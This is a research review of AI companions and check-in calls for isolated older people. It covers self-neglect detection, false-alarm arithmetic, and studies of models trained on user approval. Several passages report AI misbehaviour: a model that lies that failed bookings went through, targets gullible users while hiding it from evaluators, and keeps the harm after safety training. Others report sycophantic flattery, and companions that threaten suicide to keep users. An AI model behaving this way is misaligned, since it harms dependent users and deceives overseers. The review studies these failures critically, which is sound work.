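Quiet users are common. *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls* (Khor and Choi, 2026) analysed three months of CareCall conversations with 2,727 people in Jeongeup, a rural area short of carers. It sorted users into six types by features such as vocabulary, tone of voice, silences and how many calls they completed.

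| Type of user | Share | How they used the calls |
|---|---:|---|
| Silent | 24% | Answered reliably but said little |
| Task-oriented | 23% | Gave brief, efficient answers |
| Expressive | 16% | Talked a lot, with a rich vocabulary |
| Positive | 15% | Took part steadily, in a positive tone |
| Inconsistent | 12% | Spoke little and hesitantly |
| Disengaged | 9% | Rarely responded |

Almost half of the users were silent or task-oriented. The calls can confirm that these people are alive and able to reach a phone, but show much less about whether they are eating properly. The more engaged users were also more likely to be independent, so the service may collect less information about people who need more help.

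*Who is left behind* (Choi, Khor and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,990 people in Jeongeup who had agreed to receive CareCall. Over three months, 11.2% answered none of the calls. These people were more likely to have low incomes, to live with others or to have difficulty with everyday tasks. Someone who can't get to the phone in time is also more likely to need help with washing and cooking.

A more hopeful result from the same study is that people answered more of their calls if they were older, lived alone or had more symptoms of depression. Mrs Hallam fits two of these descriptions. Smartphone owners missed more calls, although Khor and Choi found that more engaged users were more likely to own one. These results are compatible, because a person can answer few calls but talk freely in each.

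### Trials of calls and robots

Kang and colleagues tested CareCall with 80 people who had dementia and lived in the community. Their average age was about 80, and most lived alone. After 63 calls over 31 weeks, the median score on a 15-point depression scale had fallen from 8.5 to 6.0, and the median memory score had risen from 3 to 4 out of 10.

The study had no comparison group, so the calls may not have caused either change. High depression scores, like the maltreatment scores in the Texas trial, often fall without any help, and people can do better on a memory test the second time they take it. The men's attention scores got worse. One co-author, Ok Sang-houn, is a Naver executive. The calls may still have helped, but it would take a randomised trial to show that.

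A research team at Seoul National University has run such a trial with a rival service from SK Telecom. The Asia Business Daily reported in 2023 that SK Telecom provided weekly check-in calls for most of Seoul's districts. According to the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), the team planned to give one group two AI calls a week for 12 weeks on top of usual care, which already included home visits and phone checks from care staff. The other group would receive only usual care.

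The trial enrolled 400 participants, who may include the care workers the team also planned to survey. It was due to finish in March 2026. The registry lists no results, and the team plans to publish by March 2027.

Even good results would leave the main question about self-neglect open. The trial mainly measures loneliness, along with depression, frailty and other outcomes, largely through questionnaires. The listed outcomes don't include emergencies found or missed, hospital stays or deaths. The team also excluded people whose cognitive impairment or mental illness made it hard for them to communicate, so Mrs Hallam in version C would probably not have qualified.

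*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants. On average, the systems reduced depression by a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Most of this reduction came from programmes for training memory and thinking. Systems meant mainly for companionship had almost no average effect on depression, though the trials were too small to rule out a moderate one.

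Only three of the eight trials measured loneliness, in 190 people in total. Their combined estimate was so uncertain that it was compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm. Most of the trials tested cognitive training or robots, including a robotic seal that can't hold a conversation, and none tested check-in calls.

The trial that came closest to testing a spoken companion enrolled 50 older Americans with chronic pain. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, both groups used a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness fell in the group with an enhanced routine. Because both groups had a voice assistant, the trial can show whether the extra features helped, but not what would have happened without one.

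### Whether a companion replaces people who would notice

Other people report most of the self-neglect that services hear about. If Mrs Hallam had fewer visitors because of her companion, her decline could therefore be harder to notice, even if she enjoyed talking to it. In Tuoi Tre News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone, says she prefers her AI doll to people.

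The best evidence on this comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The researchers surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

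The links between chatbot use, time with people and well-being were weak. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent about 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with people. One standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.15 of a standard deviation higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect of chatbot use on well-being, through lost company, of about 0.03 of a standard deviation (Zhang and colleagues report 0.02).

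It is also unclear which causes which, because the second survey measured chatbot use and time with people at once. For example, a person may start talking to a chatbot more after their friends move away. Almost two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey, and the study did not focus on older people living alone.

Some evidence from older people points the other way. The same review of loneliness research describes 291 older adults living alone, among whom frequent use of an AI smart speaker was associated with reduced loneliness two months later. But less loneliness wouldn't necessarily mean more visitors, since a woman who feels less lonely because of her speaker might call her sister less often.

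The Seoul pilot had a sensible safeguard because its AI calls came on top of the check-up calls that most participants were already getting from officials. Jo and colleagues say both kinds of call were kept partly because the pilot was short, so a council could later cut the human calls to save money. It would then lose the people best placed to notice problems the AI had missed.

A companion can also notice if Mrs Hallam stops mentioning the friend who used to come on Tuesdays. It could ask what happened and encourage her to ring the friend.

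### Detecting cognitive decline from speech

A companion that hears someone speak every day may be able to detect the start of dementia. *Estimation of the Cognitive Functioning of the Elderly by AI Agents* cites a British study in which people with mild cognitive impairment, a stage between normal ageing and dementia, spoke for less time than healthy people when a virtual agent asked them questions. In 2022, the Japanese telecoms company NTT launched a free phone line that uses AI to check callers' cognitive function from what they say and how they sound.

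Short answers are a weak sign on their own. In Jeongeup, almost half of CareCall's users spoke briefly or hardly at all, and many of them may have been in good health. More complex methods also use pauses, grammar, vocabulary and repetition.

These methods can do well in controlled tests. In the ADReSS Challenge (2020), research teams used recordings of people describing a picture to identify which of them had Alzheimer's disease. One of the best entries, by Yuan and colleagues, correctly classified 43 of the 48 people in the test. In *Prediction of Alzheimer's disease progression within 6 years using speech* (2024), Amini and colleagues used recorded interviews to predict, with 78.5% accuracy, which of 166 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within six years.

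Everyday calls are a harder test than the ADReSS recordings, in which half of the people had Alzheimer's and everyone described the same picture. Most companion users don't have dementia, and they talk about whatever they like, sometimes with the television on. CareCall's calls last about 90 seconds on average. Loose dentures, a heavy cold or a new phone could also change how someone sounds.

A companion has an advantage over these tests because it can compare how Mrs Hallam talks now with how she used to talk. Short answers tonight mean little if she has always given them, but a doctor should hear about it if she used to tell long stories about her late husband and now loses track of what she was saying after a sentence. Researchers would need to follow many users for years, with regular medical assessments, to learn how often such changes indicate dementia.

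Cognitive decline is also an unreliable sign of self-neglect, because some people who neglect themselves score normally on memory tests, and many people with early dementia eat well and take their tablets. *LLM-enhanced Health Monitoring and Intervention for People with Dementia* describes a more direct approach, which uses keywords, context and a language model to find signs of health risks in what people say. Its developers have yet to test how well it works.

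### How many alerts would be right

An invented example shows why even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a companion has 10,000 users, of whom 2%, or 200, are in serious self-neglect. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it raises an alert for 80% of those 200, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it raises no alert for 95% of the other users.

| | In serious self-neglect | Not in serious self-neglect | Total |
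|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| No alert | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 25%. The detector rarely flags a healthy user, but healthy users outnumber those in serious self-neglect by 49 to 1.

If users resembled those in Jeongeup and 11.2% never answered, the detector would have nothing to analyse for 1,120 people. About 22 of the 200 would be among them, or more if people who never answer are at higher risk. The detector would then find about 142 instead of 160. Staff would also receive reports of 1,120 unanswered calls, more than all the other alerts combined.

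#### Checking every week

Repeating the check gives the detector another chance to find the people it missed, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose staff deal with the first 160 real cases and the detector's mistakes are independent from week to week. In the second week, it finds 32 of the remaining 40 cases and raises another 490 false alarms, so only 6% of that week's alerts are correct.

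Eventually, most true alerts will be about people staff already know. If two more users begin to neglect themselves each week, staff will find about two new cases a week among roughly 490 false alarms. Over a year, 93% of the users who are well would trigger at least one false alert.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for alerts in two consecutive weeks. If the detector's mistakes were independent from week to week, it would then find 128 of the 200 people and raise only about 25 false alarms, so 84% of its alerts would be right. But real mistakes tend to repeat. A man who jokes every week that he is ready to die would trigger an alert every week, so waiting wouldn't prevent false alarms about people like him. A companion also needs separate rules for emergencies and slow decline, because it can't wait a week when someone's speech suddenly slurs or when, like Chung, they are too ill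 to talk.

#### Having too few staff

If a worker needs 20 minutes to read the transcript, ring the user and record the result, 650 alerts take about 217 hours, or a week's work for about six full-time staff. A service with only two staff can handle about 210 alerts a week. If they take alerts in no particular order, they will reach about 52 of the 200 people in serious self-neglect. The other alerts will wait in a queue, as the police referral about John in Ealing did.

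The company could make the detector stricter. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity fell to 60%, there would be 218 alerts, 120 of them correct. Two workers could almost keep up, and would reach far more people in serious self-neglect than before. But the detector would miss 80 of the 200 people in that condition, and a company that set the threshold to suit its staffing would have to accept leaving them without help.

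Whether 25% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. A false alarm from CareCall does little harm, because a social worker calls someone who is fine. A false report to Adult Protective Services (APS) could send an investigator to the home of someone who is well. APS confirmed 70% of the self-neglect allegations made by social workers in the Texas trial, but those social workers had been inside people's homes.

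A companion with a detector like this one should therefore use most alerts to decide what to ask next. It could ask Mrs Hallam what she had for lunch, or whether a nurse may ring her tomorrow.

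## Experiments on AI models trained to please their users

Some developers train their models partly on whether users like the replies. Mrs Hallam may prefer a companion that never mentions food or tablets, so this training could teach it not to ask what she had for lunch.

### How approval becomes a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It starts with a model that can already predict text and trains it on examples of good replies. It then repeats three steps many times:

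1. The model receives a prompt and writes replies to it.
2. Several reward signals score each reply, for instance on whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
3. OpenAI adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

If training heavily rewards users' approval, the model can become sycophantic, which means it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

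Suppose Mrs Hallam tells her companion she has had a tiring day. It could just comfort her, or it could also ask whether she took her tablets. Suppose users like her give a thumbs-up to 30% of replies that only comfort and a thumbs-down to 2%, while replies that also ask get a thumbs-up 22% of the time and a thumbs-down 8% of the time. If a thumbs-up scores 1 and a thumbs-down scores −1, replies that only comfort average 0.28 and replies that also ask average 0.14. If each round of training then cut the odds of asking by 10%, a model that started by asking on half of all evenings would ask on about one in nine after 20 rounds.

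These numbers are invented, but two things in the example apply generally. Mrs Hallam can't give a thumbs-down to a question the companion never asked, so staying silent doesn't lower its rating. And if years of missed tablets damage her eyesight, the company will have used tonight's rating long before then.

In version A, where she understands the risk and has refused, a companion that learned to drop the subject might be doing the right thing. But she could give the same ratings in version B, where she keeps promising to act and never does, and in version C, where she can't follow the explanation. Training on those ratings would make the companion more likely to stay silent in all three versions.

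Replacing users with expert graders might not help. The rubric in *CompanionBench*, a 2026 test of emotional companionship, counts it as a failure to ask "Have you tried..." in the first turn or two, or to press for a next step in every turn. This is sensible when someone is grieving and wants company, but a developer who used the rubric as a reward could still train a companion to avoid practical questions.

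### Ratings, return visits and time spent

A company might train a model on ratings and look at return visits only when deciding which version to release. This can still favour a model that avoids awkward subjects. If the company tries out ten versions and keeps the one that brings the most users back, it is selecting for whatever brought them back.

OpenAI has confirmed that it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for one ChatGPT update. It also tests each model on a small group of users before release and looks at their ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, but that it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

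OpenAI treats a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. This is reasonable for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. But Mrs Hallam might return every evening because the companion helps her or because nobody else rings, and the number of visits would be the same in both cases. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, reports that the company's success depends partly on continually increasing how many people use and pay for ChatGPT.

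At least one companion company, Chai Research, has used engagement more directly. It trained a model to predict which replies would keep people talking, then used it to discard low-scoring replies before users saw them (Irvine et al., 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). Average conversations became up to 70% longer. Few other companion companies have published what they reward in training, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a companion's silence about medicine comes from its training, its instructions or chance.

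### A model that learned whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on training with user feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers updated the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

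The experiments used four settings, with 128,000 opening situations in total. Some simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. Others were undecided about a harmful action, asked a chatbot to book a ticket when the booking tool was broken, or asked political questions.

The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, and it told users that failed bookings had gone through, because they gave it lower ratings when it mentioned the error. It also learned not to mention the bad consequences of what undecided users were considering. Of these results, this omission is the most similar to a companion that stops mentioning its user's tablets.

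The researchers then made only some of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and behave properly with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would find that about 98 in 100 were with users it treated well.

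Mrs Hallam gives similar cues when she thanks the companion every evening and agrees with whatever it suggests. But the experiment used invented users whose descriptions said they were gullible, and each therapy conversation lasted only one exchange. It shows that this kind of training can lead a model to target gullible users, but it did not measure how often commercial companions do so.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

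Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on the 24th and began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

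The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, one version became the favourite because users returned to it more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it.

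This is good evidence that a large company can release a harmful model because users like it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The flattery was also obvious enough that users noticed it within days, whereas they would have nothing to notice if a companion gradually stopped asking about medicine.

### Warmth and wrong answers

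A developer can also make a companion too agreeable without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

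The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points, so the size of the increase depends on the tests counted. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

Mrs Hallam could easily say in one message that she feels low tonight and that the tablets can't do much good at her age anyway. A model trained to be warm is more likely than the original to agree with her about the tablets. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, with one exception, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

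In this study, the user always asked a question, and the questions had clear right answers. A companion deciding whether to bring up the tablets can fail her by not mentioning them, even if it says nothing false. The study is therefore strong evidence about what a warm model says when a user asks about medicine, but only indirect evidence about whether it raises the subject.

### What agreeable companions do to other relationships

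An agreeable companion might also make talking to other people feel like more effort. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people. In the longest, 1,364 Americans either had no AI or discussed personal matters with one every other day for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whether the AI agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

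By the end, people with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and people with the agreeable AI didn't spend less time with others. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is better evidence on that point than the earlier survey of Character.AI users.

In a separate study, people who had just talked to the agreeable AI were more likely to feel they had discussed their problem enough. This could matter more to Mrs Hallam than a small drop in satisfaction. If she has told the companion about her nausea and it has sympathised, she may see no reason to tell her son, who could drive her to the doctor. The researchers measured what people expected of their next conversation, but didn't check whether it took place.

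They also let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, mostly because they felt that it understood them and was easy to talk to. A company that follows its customers' choices therefore has a reason to sell it. But nearly half of the participants chose one of the others, so a more candid companion would have customers too.

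Some companions go beyond agreeing with people and try to stop them leaving. In Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), 16 people aged 18 to 25 described their romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them into talking for longer and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it online and by contacting people who had posted about their companions, so the study can't show how common this is. It also can't show whether the behaviour came from a training reward, from written instructions or from romantic stories in the models' training data. Whatever the cause, a companion that claimed to need Mrs Hallam could keep her talking past supper.

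Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, tested whether general-purpose models encourage attachment. Another AI played four users who became steadily more attached over up to 12 turns, including Ray, a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree. When the user also became more dependent and treated the model more like a person, six of the eight models reinforced this significantly more than in ordinary conversations. Two AI judges agreed well on which models were worst but reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of any effect. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that companies' training choices matter more than model size.

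### When someone asks for worse care

Relatives also ask AI for advice about older people. For *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines. In a third of them, an adult child asked for advice about an older parent. The other cases involved children and animals. An AI played the person asking, who was neutral in some conversations and wanted an inferior treatment in others. The researchers kept the medical facts the same, and each conversation ran for up to five turns.

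All the models except Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave appropriate advice in 88% to 96% of neutral first replies. But when the person kept asking for the inferior option, more of the cases that a model had first answered well ended in bad advice. The share was 10 to 51 percentage points higher than in neutral conversations, depending on the model.

Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of these cases at the first reply, in 42% after one more message and in 70% by the fifth turn, compared with 19% in neutral conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 34% when the person simply preferred the inferior option, and 65% when they also stressed practical difficulties. If Mrs Hallam's son told a companion that he couldn't visit until the weekend and would rather leave the doctor until then, he would be combining a preference with a practical difficulty, the kind of pressure that was most effective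 at drawing out inappropriate advice.

In 112 of the cases about older people, the researchers had the patient make the same request. Overall, the models gave way about as much to the patient as to the adult child. They also often advised the child without asking what the parent wanted. A companion that talks to both Mrs Hallam and her son could therefore follow whichever of them spoke last.

An AI judge decided which advice was inappropriate, and two medical trainees who checked 60 conversations also found that models gave way more under pressure. The judge also recorded whether a model had recommended or "permitted" the inferior action. That standard is hard to apply to self-neglect, because in version A a companion should permit Mrs Hallam to leave her tablets in the box. It would be sycophantic only if it told her that doing so was safe.

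### Memory and long conversations

A companion that remembers past conversations is more likely to notice that a user's health is getting worse, but it may also come to treat the decline as normal. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemEvoBench* by giving nine models a mixture of accurate and misleading memories and then asking them for advice. In one example, a user who has had the "same old" breathlessness a few times a year asks for a rule for when to seek medical care. The misled model tells the user to wait at home for 24 hours if the episode matches the usual pattern.

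Each test had three rounds, and the model's answers went into its memory after each round. In some tests, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and marked down cautious advice. The table gives the percentage of misled answers in the last round, across 108 questions about health, food, money and other subjects.

| Model | Memory only | With biased feedback | With feedback and safety instructions | With feedback and correction tools |
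|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 59 | 78 | 65 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 80 | 66 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 77 | 64 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 94 | 84 | 77 |

The feedback changed only what these models remembered, without retraining them, and that was enough to make most of them worse. So a companion could learn to avoid the subject of Mrs Hallam's tablets even if its maker never used her ratings for training. The tools that helped most let a model search the web and correct its own memories.

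The percentages are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers wrote the memories to mislead and all four models in the table are at least a generation old. Comparing results with and without the memories is more informative. On the first question, Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong 27% of the time without the memories and 67% with them.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found a related failure in real conversations. The study drew on ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge scored the advice twice, once on its own and once alongside a summary of what the same user had revealed in earlier conversations.

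Judged in isolation, about one conversation in five contained high-risk advice. When the conversations were judged with the summary, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of those that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for that person. For example, advice on fasting may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who has mentioned an eating disorder. Similarly, saying it's fine to skip supper may be harmless to most people but dangerous to a woman with diabetes who is barely eating.

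Some of these failures may have occurred because ChatGPT lacked access to earlier conversations, not because it ignored them. High-risk advice became steadily more common from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. Part of the increase may have come from people asking the newer models harder questions.

#### Following up after a crisis

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied what an assistant does after it learns something worrying. They built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The assistant was Gemma 4, an open model from Google, with a memory system added.

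The model did something actively harmful in about 2% of sessions. Much more often, it left out something clinicians would expect, usually checking how the person was doing or planning what to do next. When users didn't mention the crisis again, it left something out in 59% of sessions after suicidal thoughts, 61% after self-harm and 83% after anxiety. When users did mention the crisis, the figures were 31%, 38% and 67%.

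Some of these omissions were probably tactful, since a person who wants help with a recipe may not want to hear about last month's crisis. The drop still matters because it means the assistant depended on the user to raise the subject, which Mrs Hallam won't do. The assistant also gave the most premature advice to users whose recovery had stalled. In version B, a companion like this might say nothing for weeks and then push too hard.

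#### Asking about danger

The newest models do well when a danger comes up during a conversation about mental health. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models on the same 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Most involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes hinted at rather than stated. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk, 96.11.

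Earlier models did much worse on a different test. *InvisibleBench* (2025) evaluated four of them in 68 conversations with people caring for relatives, and they missed 55% to 88% of the signs of a crisis.

In K-Bench, models were weakest at exploring risk, which means asking about the danger, its context and what might protect the person. The average score for this was 79.9 and the lowest was 22.1, compared with an average of 99.8 for clinical judgement. Mrs Hallam's companion needs to be able to explore risk because she says she is fine, so it has to ask further questions.

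Companion apps may do worse than the general models in K-Bench. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika, a popular companion app, with simulated users who had problems such as depression and eating disorders. Across 1,674 exchanges, Replika frequently mirrored or normalised what these users said about self-harm and disordered eating.

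### The experiment nobody has published

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test whether an AI companion will bring up signs of self-neglect without being asked. The simulated users in these studies ask a medical question, reveal a crisis or talk about their mental health. None of them mentions a sign of self-neglect in passing, such as having toast for supper four nights in a row.

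Existing lists of risks make self-neglect easy to overlook. The self-harm category in *CompanionSafe* (2026) covers encouraging people to harm themselves intentionally and failing to respond to an imminent crisis. Neither describes the case of a woman who eats slightly less each week. The privacy category includes unnecessarily asking for sensitive information without informed consent, so a careless developer could treat a question about her tablets as a fault.

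Researchers could build a test fairly easily. They could write sixty evenings of ordinary conversation in which Mrs Hallam eats less and less and doesn't collect her prescription, and another sixty in which she eats just as little at home because she has lunch next door. They could record how many evenings pass in the first set before the companion asks about her meals or prescription, and how often it raises concerns in the second set, where she is well. They could also check whether it responds differently to versions A, B and C. Running the same model through the test before and after training on users' ratings would show whether that training made it less likely to raise concerns.

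### Whether training can fix this

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained three of their models on replies rewritten in a direct, brief and unemotional style, which they called cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Further training therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate. But Mrs Hallam probably wouldn't talk to a cold companion every evening, so a company would have to make one that was both warm and accurate, which this experiment didn't attempt.

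Differences between existing models suggest there is room to improve. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the best model gave in far less than the worst under the same pressure from relatives. In K-Bench, telling models to behave more like therapists improved some of the weaker ones, but giving them more time to reason made no difference on average.

After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users' ratings looked good. These checks address the mistake OpenAI made with that update, but they would catch a companion that ignores self-neglect only if somebody wrote a test for that.

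Training against bad behaviour can also hide it. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, the model did better on safety tests but remained almost as harmful to the users it had learned to target. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. A company that wants to know how its companion treats people like Mrs Hallam should therefore score its conversations with dependent, agreeable users separately, because good results for everyone else could hide harm to them.

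## What users and older people say about a machine that might report them

If Mrs Hallam expected her AI companion to ring her son, she might stop confiding in it, and it could then fail to help her even if it had noticed her decline. Most studies of this worry are based on people's views of care robots they have never lived with. A few recent ones are based on interviews with people who already use AI for their health or mood.

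### Focus groups on a robot that urges, refuses or informs

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, wanted to know whether potential users agreed with their earlier framework, which normally put autonomy first. They and their partners held 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Nine groups were of older people, six of unpaid carers such as relatives and friends, and six of paid carers. Each group discussed four invented users of a home robot:

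- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and needs to move around. She ignores the robot's prompts and tells her nurse that she is moving more. The robot has a record of what she really does.
- Frank, 89, has one friend left to talk to about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to steer him towards an online forum.
- Nina, 70, shouts at her daughter and her carers. The robot withholds help until she asks politely.
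- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and won't let the robot alert his family. After one fall he lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection. He also gambles online.

Older people looked for a compromise, and mostly thought the user's wishes should prevail if there was none. Unpaid carers relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were the least willing to concede. One would have told Louis that alerts about his falls were "the bare minimum" for supporting him at home, so he could have refused them only by giving up his care.

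Few participants objected to reminders about prescribed medicine, but participants were more doubtful about using the robot to stop someone smoking, drinking or eating badly. Some saw its tirelessness as an advantage, while others thought it might wear a person down until they complied, and considered this coercion. Participants also disliked the robot refusing to help, partly because the user might depend on it. For example, Marie might become dehydrated if the robot tried to make her fetch her own drinks.

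Participants generally prioritized autonomy, but serious falls were the main exception. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after such a fall even if Louis had told it not to. Participants would give him time to get up first, and one paid carer suggested ten minutes. They would let him choose whom the robot told, as long as it told someone. The groups did not agree on when the robot should override him.

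Draper and Sorell extend this reasoning to medicines and suggest that a robot should alert someone if missed doses reach a dangerous level, but this is their own inference from the discussions of falls. Louis can't help himself while he is stuck on the floor, whereas Mrs Hallam in version A could ring a doctor any day. They also oppose letting professionals use the robot's records to check whether patients are telling the truth, since patients without robots can lie to their nurses. On that view, the nurse shouldn't learn from the robot that Marie has stayed in her chair unless Marie agrees.

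### Whom the robot may tell

In *Care, monitoring, and companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) examined what the same groups thought about passing on information. Older people were the most willing to let the robot report to nurses, although their own privacy was at stake. A few disagreed, and one called this kind of monitoring "unethical".

Participants were warier of giving health information to relatives. One older person in the Hertfordshire group thought Louis's daughters-in-law should be told about falls he couldn't get up from, but not about anything too personal. Several people wanted his sons to make the decisions, even though the daughters-in-law did much of the caring. Some paid carers suspected that the family wanted to stop his gambling to protect their inheritance. A company that made the most frequent visitor the default contact could therefore pick someone the user wouldn't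 have chosen.

A paid carer suggested that the nurse and Marie look at the robot's record together, which would be less invasive than having the robot announce that she had ignored it three times. Mrs Hallam's companion could similarly show her a message before offering to send it.

The older people's openness to nurses may not carry over to a companion app. Many participants saw the robot as an extension of the healthcare team, whereas Mrs Hallam talks to her companion because she likes it. Jenkins and Draper recognise that a user may get less benefit from a robot's company if they don't trust it to keep things private. Most participants also came from panels already set up to advise the robot's developers, so they were probably more comfortable with robots than other people their age.

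### Experiments on robot nurses

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, tested how people judge a machine that overrides a refusal. In their story, set in 2035, a doctor orders a nurse to make sure an unwilling patient takes a medicine that would help but is not essential. The nurse, either a human or a robot, then forces the medicine on the patient or disobeys the doctor. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's decision from 1 to 7.

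In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library rated the robot nurse that used force about one point lower than the human nurse who did. They rated the two about equally when the nurse respected the patient's refusal. Three larger experiments found the same pattern. The robot that used force still scored lower when the story described it as competent, when the patient died the next day, and when the doctor giving the order was also an AI.

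People approved of either decision less if the patient died, although nothing in the story suggested that the nurse had caused the death. A company whose companion respected Mrs Hallam's refusal should therefore expect some blame if she died, even if it had acted properly.

The researchers also read the version in which a robot forcibly medicates the patient to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because a human would know that this was a violation. Others preferred a human because the patient could at least ask for an explanation. The residents who needed the most care were slightly less disturbed and "supposed they would get used to anything", which sounds more like resignation than approval.

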